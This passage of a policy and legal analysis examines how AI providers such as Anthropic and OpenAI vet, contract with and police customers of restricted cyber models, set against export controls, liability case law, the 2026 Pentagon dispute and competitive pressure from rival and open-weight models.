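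It is too early to tell whether the rule works, but the US government can put pressure on people far beyond the original buyer. BIS says it will consider import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported that on 24 November Malaysia was advising its data-centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Megaspeed.

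### The order to cut off foreign nationals

On 12 June 2026 the US government applied export controls directly to AI model access, ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in a statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), that the letter cited national security but gave no specific details of the concern. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

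Anthropic said that to comply with the directive it had to "abruptly disable" Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not separate users by nationality in real time, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*, so American hospitals and security teams lost the models too. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

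Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. By November it was also offering approved partners a newer Mythos model.

Most people can prove their nationality with a passport, but a provider that has never asked for it can't find it out in an evening. An internet address shows roughly where someone is, not which country issued their passport. When the hospital group's referral tool sends a request, the provider sees the hospital's API key and not the nurse who opened the list. Even a passport may not show how the rules apply to someone, because ordinary US export rules treat permanent residents much like citizens.

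Suppose 200,000 people use a model through business accounts, and the provider asks all of them to upload proof of nationality. If software can process 90% of the documents and staff need ten minutes for each of the rest, the remaining 20,000 cases take about 3,300 hours. Fifty reviewers with six productive hours a day would need 11 working days, even if every user replied at once. If half the users were foreign nationals and the process wrongly cleared 0.5% of them, 500 people would still have access that the order prohibited. A complete shutdown was the safe choice because there was a legal penalty for letting any foreign national through and none for cutting off an American.

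The provider could have restored access faster if its customers had been able to identify which of their users were affected. Employers usually know who is allowed to work for them and on what basis, so a hospital group with an individual account for each employee, rather than one shared key, could have suspended the affected accounts that evening and certified that it had done so. The ability to cut off a defined set of users quickly is a capacity condition that a provider could test in advance, with a drill like those suggested earlier for misuse alerts. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.

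However, such controls would require providers to collect sensitive information about many people who pose no risk. Nationality is also a poor predictor of whether somebody will misuse a model. For example, the test would have cleared an American criminal but not a foreign doctor at the hospital.

### Legal force against continuous visibility

Export authorities and AI providers have almost opposite strengths.

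| | Export controls on chips | Conditions on AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a false statement | Fines, prison or a ban on US exports | Usually loss of access, unless a contract or another law provides more |
| Who can inspect the customer | Government officers, if the host country allows it | Mostly nobody, unless the contract gives the provider that right |
| What the supplier sees after delivery | Little, unless it services the equipment | Every request, unless it has agreed not to keep or read them |
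| How fast the supplier can stop the use | Often not at all, because the buyer has the chips | Within minutes for its own hosted service |
| Effect on competing suppliers | The same US rules bind all of them | None |

A chip seller makes its most important decision before shipping, because it can't take the chips back if a warning sign appears a month later. An AI provider can accept more uncertainty at the start because it can keep monitoring the customer and withdraw access. This is a good argument for admitting a small testing firm on modest evidence, provided that someone other than the firm monitors what it does next.

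Continuous visibility also has limits. When Speedmatrix reportedly ran chips for Alibaba, the important fact was who was behind the customer, and an AI provider can miss that too. It might see every prompt from an approved company without realising that the company was passing on requests for somebody else. Export investigators can demand documents and threaten prosecution to find out, but a provider can only ask unless its contract gives it the right to audit.

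AI providers could still copy BIS's treatment of blocked inspections. A provider's contract could require a customer to answer a request for evidence about a serious alert within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, or lose access to the restricted model until it does. The provider would not have to prove misuse. That deadline might be strict for a hospital group on a public holiday, but it can be much shorter than the months BIS has to allow for diplomacy and travel, because an AI provider only needs to reach a named contact by phone.

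## What happens when an approved customer breaks the terms

A provider can cut off a customer within minutes of learning about a breach. Software can immediately detect a missing security key, but not the departure of a customer's only competent reviewer. To learn about that, the provider needs a contract that requires the customer to report the change, with a penalty for failing to report that is large enough to make reporting worthwhile.

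### Breaches that software can punish

Under the October 2026 terms of Anthropic's cyber programme, an administrator must assign the restricted access to a particular workspace, a separate area of the company's account. For the two upper tiers, Anthropic counts all of the organisation's administrators, as well as the testers, towards the user limit. A company with 70 testers and six administrators has 76 users, one too many for Red Team Access, and all its workspaces lose cyber access until it removes someone. This penalty gives the whole team a reason to watch the list of users. But an administrator who adds one person too many could stop everyone's work in the middle of a test.

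Replacing keys every week limits the damage from an unnoticed theft. A thief who copies a seven-day key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, whereas a key with no expiry date would work until somebody discovered the theft.

After OpenAI approves a customer, Daybreak access stays off until an owner of the customer's account enables it for particular users or projects. The customer can use the same controls to remove access from an employee it suspects of breaking the terms. A change takes about 10 minutes to reach ChatGPT users and up to about 15 to reach software connections.

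OpenAI warned in its troubleshooting guide in late 2026 that individual users can lose their approval if they turn off the required account protections or no longer have a suitable hardware key registered. They then have to fix the problem, prove their identity again and go through a new review, with no guarantee of readmission.

| Condition | Automatic consequence of a breach | What the provider still can't see |
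|---|---|---|
| Limit on users (Anthropic, October 2026) | Every workspace loses cyber access | Two people sharing one login |
| Seven-day keys (Anthropic, until 15 December 2026) | The key expires | Who is holding a valid key |
| Registered internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber (OpenAI, December 2026) | The request fails | Who is at the keyboard |
| Hardware key for individuals (OpenAI, from 1 October 2026) | The user can lose approval | Whether the owner has lent the key to someone |
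| Named reviewer for the first workflow (OpenAI, December 2026) | None described | Whether the reviewer reads or understands the work |

A provider could enforce part of the reviewer's job through software that holds each high-risk task until a second employee approves it from a separate account. The software would ensure that a second account had approved the task, but the person using that account might approve everything without reading it. At Masters Pharmaceutical, the drug wholesaler described earlier, a computer held suspicious orders and staff released them without investigating.

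### The Trusted Access for Cyber addendum, clause by clause

Contracts have to cover what software can't enforce. In 2026, before OpenAI adopted the Daybreak name for its cyber programme, it required companies to accept a Participant Addendum when they applied. The addendum's six clauses modify each applicant's ordinary agreement with OpenAI, and the Japanese version of the form has the same six.

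In clause 1, the customer guarantees that its answers on the application form are "true and correct in all respects". The employee who signs the form certifies the answers only to the best of their knowledge after due inquiry, so an honest mistake by that employee can still put the customer in breach. The customer must also report material changes for as long as it uses the programme. Giving false information, or failing to tell OpenAI in writing that an answer is out of date, is a material breach of both the addendum and the main agreement.

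The promise in clause 1 is strong, but it covers only the customer's answers on the form. The form has sections on the organisation, its contact person, its relationship with OpenAI and its intended use, but none on supervision. If a company's only competent reviewer resigned, all its answers might still be true, and it would have nothing to report. If OpenAI added a question about who reviews the use, clause 1 would oblige the customer to report the resignation.

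Under clauses 2 and 3, customers may let their own staff use the models for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. Customers may not use the models to break into systems, steal passwords or data, build destructive software or help sanctioned organisations. They may still analyse malicious software and plan authorised attack exercises, as long as the work doesn't enable real-world harm or target live systems without permission.

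Clause 4, on credentials, is the most relevant to supervision. The customer may give access only to staff with a valid need and is responsible for everything anyone does with its approved account, keys and user identities. It must "immediately notify" OpenAI if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone has used them without authorisation or for a purpose outside the approved work.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement required business customers to report unauthorised access to their accounts once they became aware of it. OpenAI (2026) kept that duty in the version for US government buyers that the General Services Administration approved on 30 April 2026. Clause 4 of the addendum goes further than these contracts by also requiring customers to report reasonable suspicions and misuse by authorised staff. A hospital group that caught one of its testers attacking another hospital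 would therefore break the addendum if it didn't report the attack.

But a customer that never opens its alerts may neither know nor suspect anything, and the addendum has no equivalent of the export rule against self-blinding. OpenAI could argue that an unopened alert is a reason for suspicion, though the customer could dispute this more easily than an exporter could.

None of the six clauses requires anyone to review how staff use the model. OpenAI lets the customer decide how much supervision to provide but holds it responsible for the results of poor supervision. OpenAI's *Service terms* of 13 November 2026 are more explicit for ordinary users of its AI agents, who must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", including reviewing what the agents do.

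Clause 5 lets OpenAI take any action it considers necessary, in its sole discretion, to protect the safety, security and integrity of its services or its business. It can suspend or end access without a refund, demand more documents or assurances, or add conditions. Under the more lenient general agreement of May 2025, OpenAI can suspend the service for a violation, but it can end the whole contract for a material breach only if the customer fails to fix the problem within 30 days of written notice.

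OpenAI's power to demand documents is the closest thing in the addendum to a right of audit, though the clause doesn't mention visits. OpenAI could use this power to ask for last month's record of alerts, or to make a successful drill a condition of further access.

Clause 6 is an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. If anyone uses the approved credentials in breach of the addendum, the customer must defend OpenAI and pay what OpenAI owes to third parties as a result, including legal fees. A government body that can't legally agree to this is exempt. The main agreement's limits on the customer's liability do not apply to the addendum.

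Removing these limits mainly affects what a customer could owe for OpenAI's own losses. It matters less for third-party claims because the May 2025 agreement, which normally caps each side's liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, already excluded indemnities from the cap. Suppose a testing firm that pays $60,000 a year carelessly fails to report a stolen key, and OpenAI spends $500,000 on the investigation. The firm would owe at most $60,000 under the general cap, but it could owe the full $500,000 under the addendum if OpenAI proved the loss.

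A firm of nine people can't pay for the damage from an attack that shuts down several hospitals, even if it has signed a promise to do so. Insurance would make that promise worth more, but the addendum doesn't require customers to carry it.

Anthropic's commercial terms contain a comparable indemnity. Under the version ConductAtlas lists as last updated in May 2026, customers must cover third-party claims over their inputs or over use that breaks Anthropic's policies. Anthropic accepts no liability for losses when it suspends a customer's service, according to an excerpt ConductAtlas captured the same month. The hospital group would therefore bear the cost if a mistaken suspension took its referral tool offline.

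### Whether the terms survive under Daybreak

OpenAI introduced the Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red tiers on 10 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). The addendum probably still binds companies that accepted it, because it covers models that customers receive through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and OpenAI still describes Daybreak Access as that programme.

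The rules for new applicants are less clear. On the opening page of the current form, OpenAI still requires accurate answers and further information on request, but it sets out no legal terms there. The *Service terms* of November 2026 have no section on Daybreak either.

Some of the older rules remain in OpenAI's December 2026 guidance. Customers may use Daybreak only for approved internal work, may not resell it, and must accept a policy against cyber abuse. The guidance defines that abuse differently from the addendum and includes activity "in excess of granted authorization", such as a tester with permission to examine a hospital's website going on to open patients' records. The guidance doesn't mention the uncapped liability or the duty to report changed answers, so a company applying now should look for both in the terms it signs.

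### Serving other people with restricted access

A customer can also break the terms by selling its access on. Anthropic treats any unapproved service for customers as a violation and a ground for removal, and it approves each service or product separately. The rules of October 2026 depend on how close the outside customer gets to the model:

- **Managed service:** Outside customers never use the model, as in the nine-person firm's second application. Anthropic accepts applications.
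- **Constrained product:** Outside customers use defensive software built on Claude, but can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for Defense Access only, and requires data retention.
- **Unconstrained product:** Outside customers can, for example, prompt the model themselves. Anthropic does not yet accept applications.

OpenAI bars Daybreak customers from serving outsiders and refers them to a separate partner programme. Partners can either build approved functions into limited product workflows or sell managed services, in which their own trained staff operate the model and the client receives the outcome. A company can register through OpenAI's *Become a Daybreak partner*, but registering doesn't guarantee participation or access.

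Providers will find these rules hard to enforce from the text of requests alone. A request for help testing a login page looks the same whether the page belongs to the tester's employer or to a client. A provider could compare the web addresses in a sample of requests with the systems the customer says it owns, but only if it can read the requests.

### How the terms reach customers of cloud platforms

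A customer that uses Claude through Google has obligations to both companies. Google applies Anthropic's commercial terms to Claude on its agent platform and uses its own abuse monitoring to check that customers follow them. Under section F of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers using its most advanced models also agree that Anthropic may keep and review their inputs and outputs, even if it had promised them zero data retention.

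Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* also covers resellers, and applies its rules on using an advanced model to supplying one. A company's administrators can remove their staff's permission to accept the addendum, so that an engineer can't commit the whole company by clicking a button.

Software companies may pass the terms on to their own customers. IPsoft, for example, requires users of its AI features to comply with terms from Google and Anthropic. If one of those users broke the terms, Anthropic could cut off the software company's access but might not know which user was responsible.

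OpenAI has a more direct relationship with its cyber customers on Amazon's Bedrock service. The 2026 addendum and a Bedrock version of the services agreement also applied to them, so they had obligations to OpenAI even if they bought access through Amazon.

A platform may also be technically unable to meet a provider's conditions. Anthropic's cyber programme requires human review of automated flags by default, but in October 2026 Bedrock did not yet support such review. Anthropic therefore closed the programme to Bedrock customers and gave up sales. It made an exception for customers exempt from data retention, whom it had already excused from the review.

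### What outsiders can do

Suppose a tester at the nine-person security firm uses a restricted model to break into a hospital that never hired the firm. The hospital can go to the police and sue the tester, and possibly the firm. But it normally couldn't enforce the firm's contract with the AI provider. In the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI and its customers state that they don't intend to give anyone else a right to sue.

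California law, which governs that agreement for customers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, would make such a suit difficult even without the clause. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the state's Supreme Court held that an outsider can enforce a contract only if a motivating purpose of the parties was to benefit that outsider. It isn't enough that the outsider would gain from the contract being performed. The court therefore rejected an employee's attempt to sue her employer's payroll company.

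The hospital could instead sue the provider for negligence, but it would have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care.

### Whether conditions reduce a provider's liability or add to it

An indemnity doesn't reduce what a provider owes an outsider. If the hospital won a claim against OpenAI, OpenAI would have to pay and then try to recover the money from the security firm. Access conditions may help the provider more as evidence, because a company that vetted its customers and removed those that broke the terms can argue that it took reasonable care.

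Checking customers can also create a duty to check them properly. Section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, covers people who undertake a service for someone else that they should recognise as necessary to protect a third person. Carelessness can make them liable for physical harm if it increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty to the victim, or if someone relied on them. A patient whose treatment failed during a cyberattack might be able to show physical harm, but a bank that only lost money could not.

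American courts have distinguished a promise to inspect from a right to inspect. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), workers at foreign factories sued the retailer over its code of conduct for suppliers, which set labour standards and allowed Wal-Mart to inspect the factories. A federal appeals court ruled for Wal-Mart under California law. It held that the company had reserved a right to inspect but had not promised to use it, and that it owed the workers no duty to monitor their employers.

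OpenAI's addendum is worded similarly. It lets OpenAI ask for documents and suspend a customer, but doesn't require it to do either. A provider has a legal reason to keep its checks optional, though outsiders would be safer if it committed to them.

A provider's control over the wrongdoer might still create a duty. In 2019 a California appeals court let athletes whose coach had sexually abused them pursue a claim against USA Taekwondo, which registered coaches and could bar them from competitions. The court rejected their claim against the US Olympic Committee, which had power over USA Taekwondo but no such relationship with the coach or the athletes. The state's Supreme Court affirmed the decision in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). An AI provider also registers users and can bar them, but the victims of a cyberattack usually have no relationship with the provider, whereas the athletes competed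 in USA Taekwondo's own events.

If the provider removed a filter for approved customers, the hospital's best argument may be that the provider helped create the danger. Courts impose duties more readily on people who create a risk than on people who fail to prevent one. The argument would apply well to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which OpenAI released without real-time blocking. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim.

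In the European Union, some injured people will also be able to sue under the revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants must prove that a defect in the product caused their injury, but they don't have to prove negligence. A manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, or reduce it merely because a third party contributed to the harm. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so an injured patient could sue but the hospital could not.

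### When it pays to keep the reviewers

Lawsuits by outsiders are uncertain, so a customer's main reason to maintain its oversight may be the risk of losing access. Suppose it would otherwise save the money. It will keep up its capacity if

p × L ≥ c

where c is the yearly cost of the capacity, L is what the customer would lose if the provider cut it off, and p is the chance that the provider finds a lapse during the year and acts on it.

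Assume that reviewers cost the customer $400,000 and that losing access would cost it $5 million. Then p must be at least 8% (400,000 ÷ 5,000,000). If the customer could limit the loss to $1 million by using a rival's model, p must be at least 40%. Suppose the provider has 500 such customers, tests some of them at random with a drill, and cuts off everyone who fails. The last column shows how many drills the provider needs if customers without working reviewers always fail.

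| Penalty | Customer's loss | Required p | Drills a year for 500 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent cut-off, no good substitute | $5 million | 8% | 40 |
| Permanent cut-off, rival model available | $1 million | 40% | 200 |
| Three-week suspension, no good substitute | About $288,000 | Over 100% | No number is enough |

The last row assumes the $5 million is a year's loss, spread evenly over 52 weeks. Even if the provider caught every lapse, a three-week suspension would cost the customer less than the reviewers do. A short suspension can stop misuse in progress, but it won't persuade this customer to spend $400,000 a year on reviewers.

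Detecting lapses achieves little if the provider hesitates to cut customers off. If it finds 20% of lapses but cuts off only a quarter of the customers it catches, the chance p that a lapse leads to a cutoff falls to 5% (0.20 × 0.25), which isn't enough even at the higher loss. Rochester Drug Co-operative, the opioid wholesaler, hesitated in this way with its most profitable pharmacies.

With the same figures, punishing customers that report their own lapses gives them a reason to stay quiet. Suppose a company's reviewers resign and replacing them will take two months. If the company reports this and the provider cuts it off permanently, it loses $5 million. If it stays quiet and the chance of discovery is 8%, its expected loss is $400,000. A provider that wants truthful reports should therefore offer a grace period, perhaps with fewer users or weaker models until the new reviewers start.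 OpenAI's general agreement gives customers 30 days to fix a material breach before OpenAI can end the contract, but the cyber addendum promises no leniency to a customer that reports its own lapse.

### The record so far

In April 2026, unauthorised people used Claude Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's restricted cyber model, through a contractor's environment. According to The Verge Today's *Openai daybreak security ai* (2026), at least a few outsiders gained access to the model, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release publicly. Better screening of applicants would not have prevented this by itself, because access conditions also have to cover contractors who can reach the model. Because the access came through a contractor, the incident is weak evidence on whether approved customers supervise their staff.

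Providers publish some figures on ordinary enforcement. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of the accounts it bans. None of these figures shows how many of the offenders had passed a trusted-access review.

Neither company appears to have published how many customers it has removed from its trusted-access programmes, or any case in which it removed one for weak oversight. OpenAI has disclosed one group of removals, which resulted from a fault in its own verification process. It said in its late-2026 guide that it had corrected the fault and withdrawn access from the individual Daybreak Blue accounts affected. It apologised and told those users to apply again.

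The lack of cases could mean that customers supervise their staff well, that providers don't discover lapses, or that providers handle them privately. Their contracts favour privacy. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI and the customer each need the other's written permission to make public statements about their relationship. Most disputes that can't be settled informally go to arbitration, so a customer's challenge to its removal would seldom lead to a public judgment like the one against Masters Pharmaceutical.

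The agreement lets OpenAI share information about abusive content after it suspends a customer, if this is reasonably necessary to protect others, so it could warn a hospital under attack. OpenAI could also publish yearly totals of suspensions by cause, including failed oversight, without naming any customer.

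## Customers and competitors that weaken a provider's conditions

A provider can make demands only of a customer that needs its model. The earlier calculation of when keeping reviewers is worthwhile depended on what the customer would lose if the provider cut it off, and that loss shrinks when a rival offers a similar model on easier terms. A powerful customer can also retaliate. In 2026 the US Defense Department rejected two of Anthropic's conditions, and the government then tried to shut the company out of all federal business.

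### Human control of weapons and surveillance of Americans

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

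In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions on the department and contractors with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept these two.

The ban on mass surveillance is a use restriction, and it applies however well the department supervises its analysts. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare is also worded as a prohibition but works as a capacity condition, because the department can comply by keeping people in control of decisions to use lethal force. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, an objection that better models might remove. The company's concern about surveillance did not depend on reliability, because it argued that existing law had not been written for what AI makes possible.

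Anthropic had no way to check whether the Pentagon complied with either term. The court found that the limits were purely contractual, and that Anthropic could not technically enforce them or directly see how the Pentagon used its models. The government version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic could not see the scores. The nine-person testing firm described earlier would face much closer monitoring than the Pentagon did.

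Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic had proposed a procedure for exceptions that required the department to call the company for permission in real time. Such a procedure goes beyond requiring the customer to supervise, because it gives the provider a say in individual operations.

### Exclusion from federal business

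On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened either to designate the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, though the second implied that it was essential. Hegseth also said that the department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

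Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department ordered its units to remove the company's products within 180 days.

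The department's contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full measures could cost it multiple billions of dollars in 2026, and even $2 billion would be at least 20 times the contract's yearly value. By contrast, a hospital group that dislikes a provider's terms can only take its own business elsewhere.

The government still wanted Anthropic's models. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, White House officials discussed working with the company. According to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos around the same time. A provider with a clear technical lead evidently keeps some bargaining power, even with a customer trying to punish it.

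### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department just after the February measures and published part of the wording. The department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. In early March, OpenAI said it had added a term against intentional domestic surveillance of US persons.

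| Issue | Kind of condition | Anthropic's term | OpenAI's term, as OpenAI described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal force | Capacity condition | No lethal autonomous warfare | Human control wherever law or department policy already requires it |
| Surveillance | Use restriction | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons |
| Other uses | Use restriction | Most restrictions dropped in negotiation | All lawful purposes |
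| Provider's view of the use | Monitoring | None | Cloud service with OpenAI's own safety systems and security-cleared staff |

OpenAI's term on weapons largely adopts the customer's own rules. The department's policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which doesn't always require a person to approve each target. OpenAI said the agreement refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the department could not loosen the term by changing its policy later. In an internal memo that the court quoted, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". But if they work as OpenAI described, OpenAI has a weaker condition and a better chance of noticing a breach.

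### Two laws and two rulings

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it and had given it no fair chance to respond. The designation she reviewed was made under a law about sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also stressed that the department was free to choose another vendor.

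The other designation rested on a broader 2018 procurement law. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review such designations, and on 25 September it upheld this one by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the law covers the risk that anyone might manipulate a product so as to deny its function, which the majority held requires no bad motive. Anthropic could not turn Claude off remotely, but it shaped each new version through training, and the department would need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading "manipulate" as covering deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own restrictions.

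The two courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought it was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, while the Washington majority thought it had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. The majority's view is worse for providers that set access conditions, because it lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems simply for insisting on one. Henderson warned that any replacement for Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or face designation.

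On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands, while Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

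The dispute has also affected other customers, who were reacting to the government's measures rather than to Anthropic's conditions on their own use. One Anthropic partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its FDA work, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. After the September ruling, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products.

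### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's main argument is democratic. Hegseth said that the president and the American people should determine what the armed forces do, "not unelected tech executives". A law passed by Congress applies to everyone and voters can change it, whereas a company can write its usage policy as it likes. This strong argument resembles Van Loo's concern about unaccountable private authority. Thayer made a more practical argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), that the military faces uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. The appeals court's majority took this worry seriously, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes its concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

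Anthropic replied that it did not want to make military decisions, and that its limits came from knowledge the department might lack about how its models fail. A manufacturer that knows its brakes overheat above a certain speed has good reason to refuse to certify the car for racing. This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where Anthropic was mainly judging what the law ought to prohibit.

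If several companies can supply a comparable model, an elected government can still do anything lawful when one of them refuses. A refusal works like a veto only when a single company can supply the model. Hegseth's remark about other vendors therefore undermined his complaint that Anthropic was seizing a veto, but it also showed why Anthropic's conditions could do little to change what the military did.

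### Tailored terms and procurement clauses

Anthropic's usage policy prohibits using Claude to develop weapons, manage a battlefield or track people without their consent. But it lets Anthropic adapt these restrictions in contracts with certain government customers to fit their public mission and legal authority. Before doing so, Anthropic must judge that the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate to reduce the potential harm.

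This clause makes sense because an intelligence agency has legal powers and duties that a private company lacks. Its weakness is that a large customer can bargain over restrictions in private, because Anthropic judges adequacy itself and the policy does not require it to publish the tailored terms or test the agency's supervision. In the Pentagon talks, Anthropic gave up most of its limits before the public heard of the disagreement.

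Procurement clauses can weaken a provider's conditions by setting the buyer's terms for every supplier at once. Hegseth's January memo did this for defence contracts. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchasing for civilian agencies, proposed a clause giving the government a licence to use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. If every vendor has to accept such a clause, a provider that wants to keep its own limits has to give up the sale. However, an agency could use a model for any lawful purpose and still agree to capacity conditions, such as naming a responsible official and passing regular drills.

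### How much a rival's terms limit a provider

The most a provider can demand of ordinary customers is roughly the extra value its model gives them over the best alternative with lighter terms. Suppose a company can choose between three models, and its reviewers would cost $400,000 a year. The table shows what each model is worth to the company after it pays for the model itself.

| Model | Yearly value without reviewers | If only the leading provider requires reviewers | If both providers require them |
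|---|---|---|---|
| Leading provider's | $3.0 million | $2.6 million | $2.6 million |
| Rival provider's | $2.8 million | $2.8 million | $2.4 million |
| Open-weight model | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |

If only the leading provider requires reviewers, the company switches to the rival, because it will stay with the leader only if the condition costs $200,000 or less. If both providers require reviewers, the company stays with the leader, and the limit rises to $500,000. Above that, the company would do better with the open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run.

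The dispute over data retention fits this pattern fairly well. Anthropic began requiring 30-day storage in June 2026. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it warned that the policy posed risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI presented an alternative on 19 August, and Anthropic announced its own 13 days later. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* noted that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on its alternative, so OpenAI's announcement can't have been the only cause. Anthropic also kept the automated monitoring and mainly changed who holds and reviews the data. A company can also relax its conditions without pressure from a rival, as Tesla did when it lowered its Safety Score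 threshold.

### Models that anyone can download

Nobody can enforce a capacity condition on a model that people run on their own computers. A licence may restrict its use, but the developer can't see requests or cut off access. The best open-weight models are some months behind the strongest restricted ones, so a condition on a particular ability works only until a downloadable model has the same ability. That delay may still be valuable. If defenders can use a model to find software flaws for eight months before attackers can download an equivalent, they can repair many of the flaws first.

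Strict conditions can also backfire if they drive customers with poor oversight to models that nobody monitors. Assume that 100 such customers would cause two serious incidents a year under a provider's monitoring, or five if they all used an open-weight model. If the provider turns them all away, the expected number falls to 1.5 if 30 switch to the open-weight model, but rises to three if 60 do. Refusing them reduces the expected number of incidents only if fewer than 40 switch. Providers could estimate how many do by surveying the applicants they reject.

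### What competitors may agree on

Providers could remove the incentive to undercut each other by adopting the same conditions, but competition law limits how they can coordinate. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that they could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition was dangerous. AI providers that agreed not to compete by loosening their access terms might have to make much the same argument.

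Genuine technical standards are safer under competition law. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit packed a standards body's meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from liability, but it accepted that safety standards can benefit competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure keeps interested members from biasing them. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, standards are normally acceptable if they are open to all participants, transparent, available on fair terms and voluntary.

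Providers could probably publish a common definition of competent supervision, a common drill and a single audit report that a customer could show to all of them, while each decided separately whom to admit. They would take a much greater legal risk if they agreed to refuse every customer that failed to meet the standard, or to shut out anyone another provider had removed. But a standard that providers are free to ignore is also the least useful against a rival that offers customers easier terms.

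### Legal duties and the September accord

Legislation can keep competitors from weakening a provider's conditions because it binds them without their consent, as the FDA's drug-safety rules do. A duty on deployers goes further than one on providers because it applies whichever model the deployer chooses. An employer in the European Union that ranks applicants with an open-weight model will have the same oversight duties under Article 26 of the AI Act as one that uses Claude. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled a dispute like the Pentagon's.

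The US government has so far relied on providers' voluntary commitments. AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

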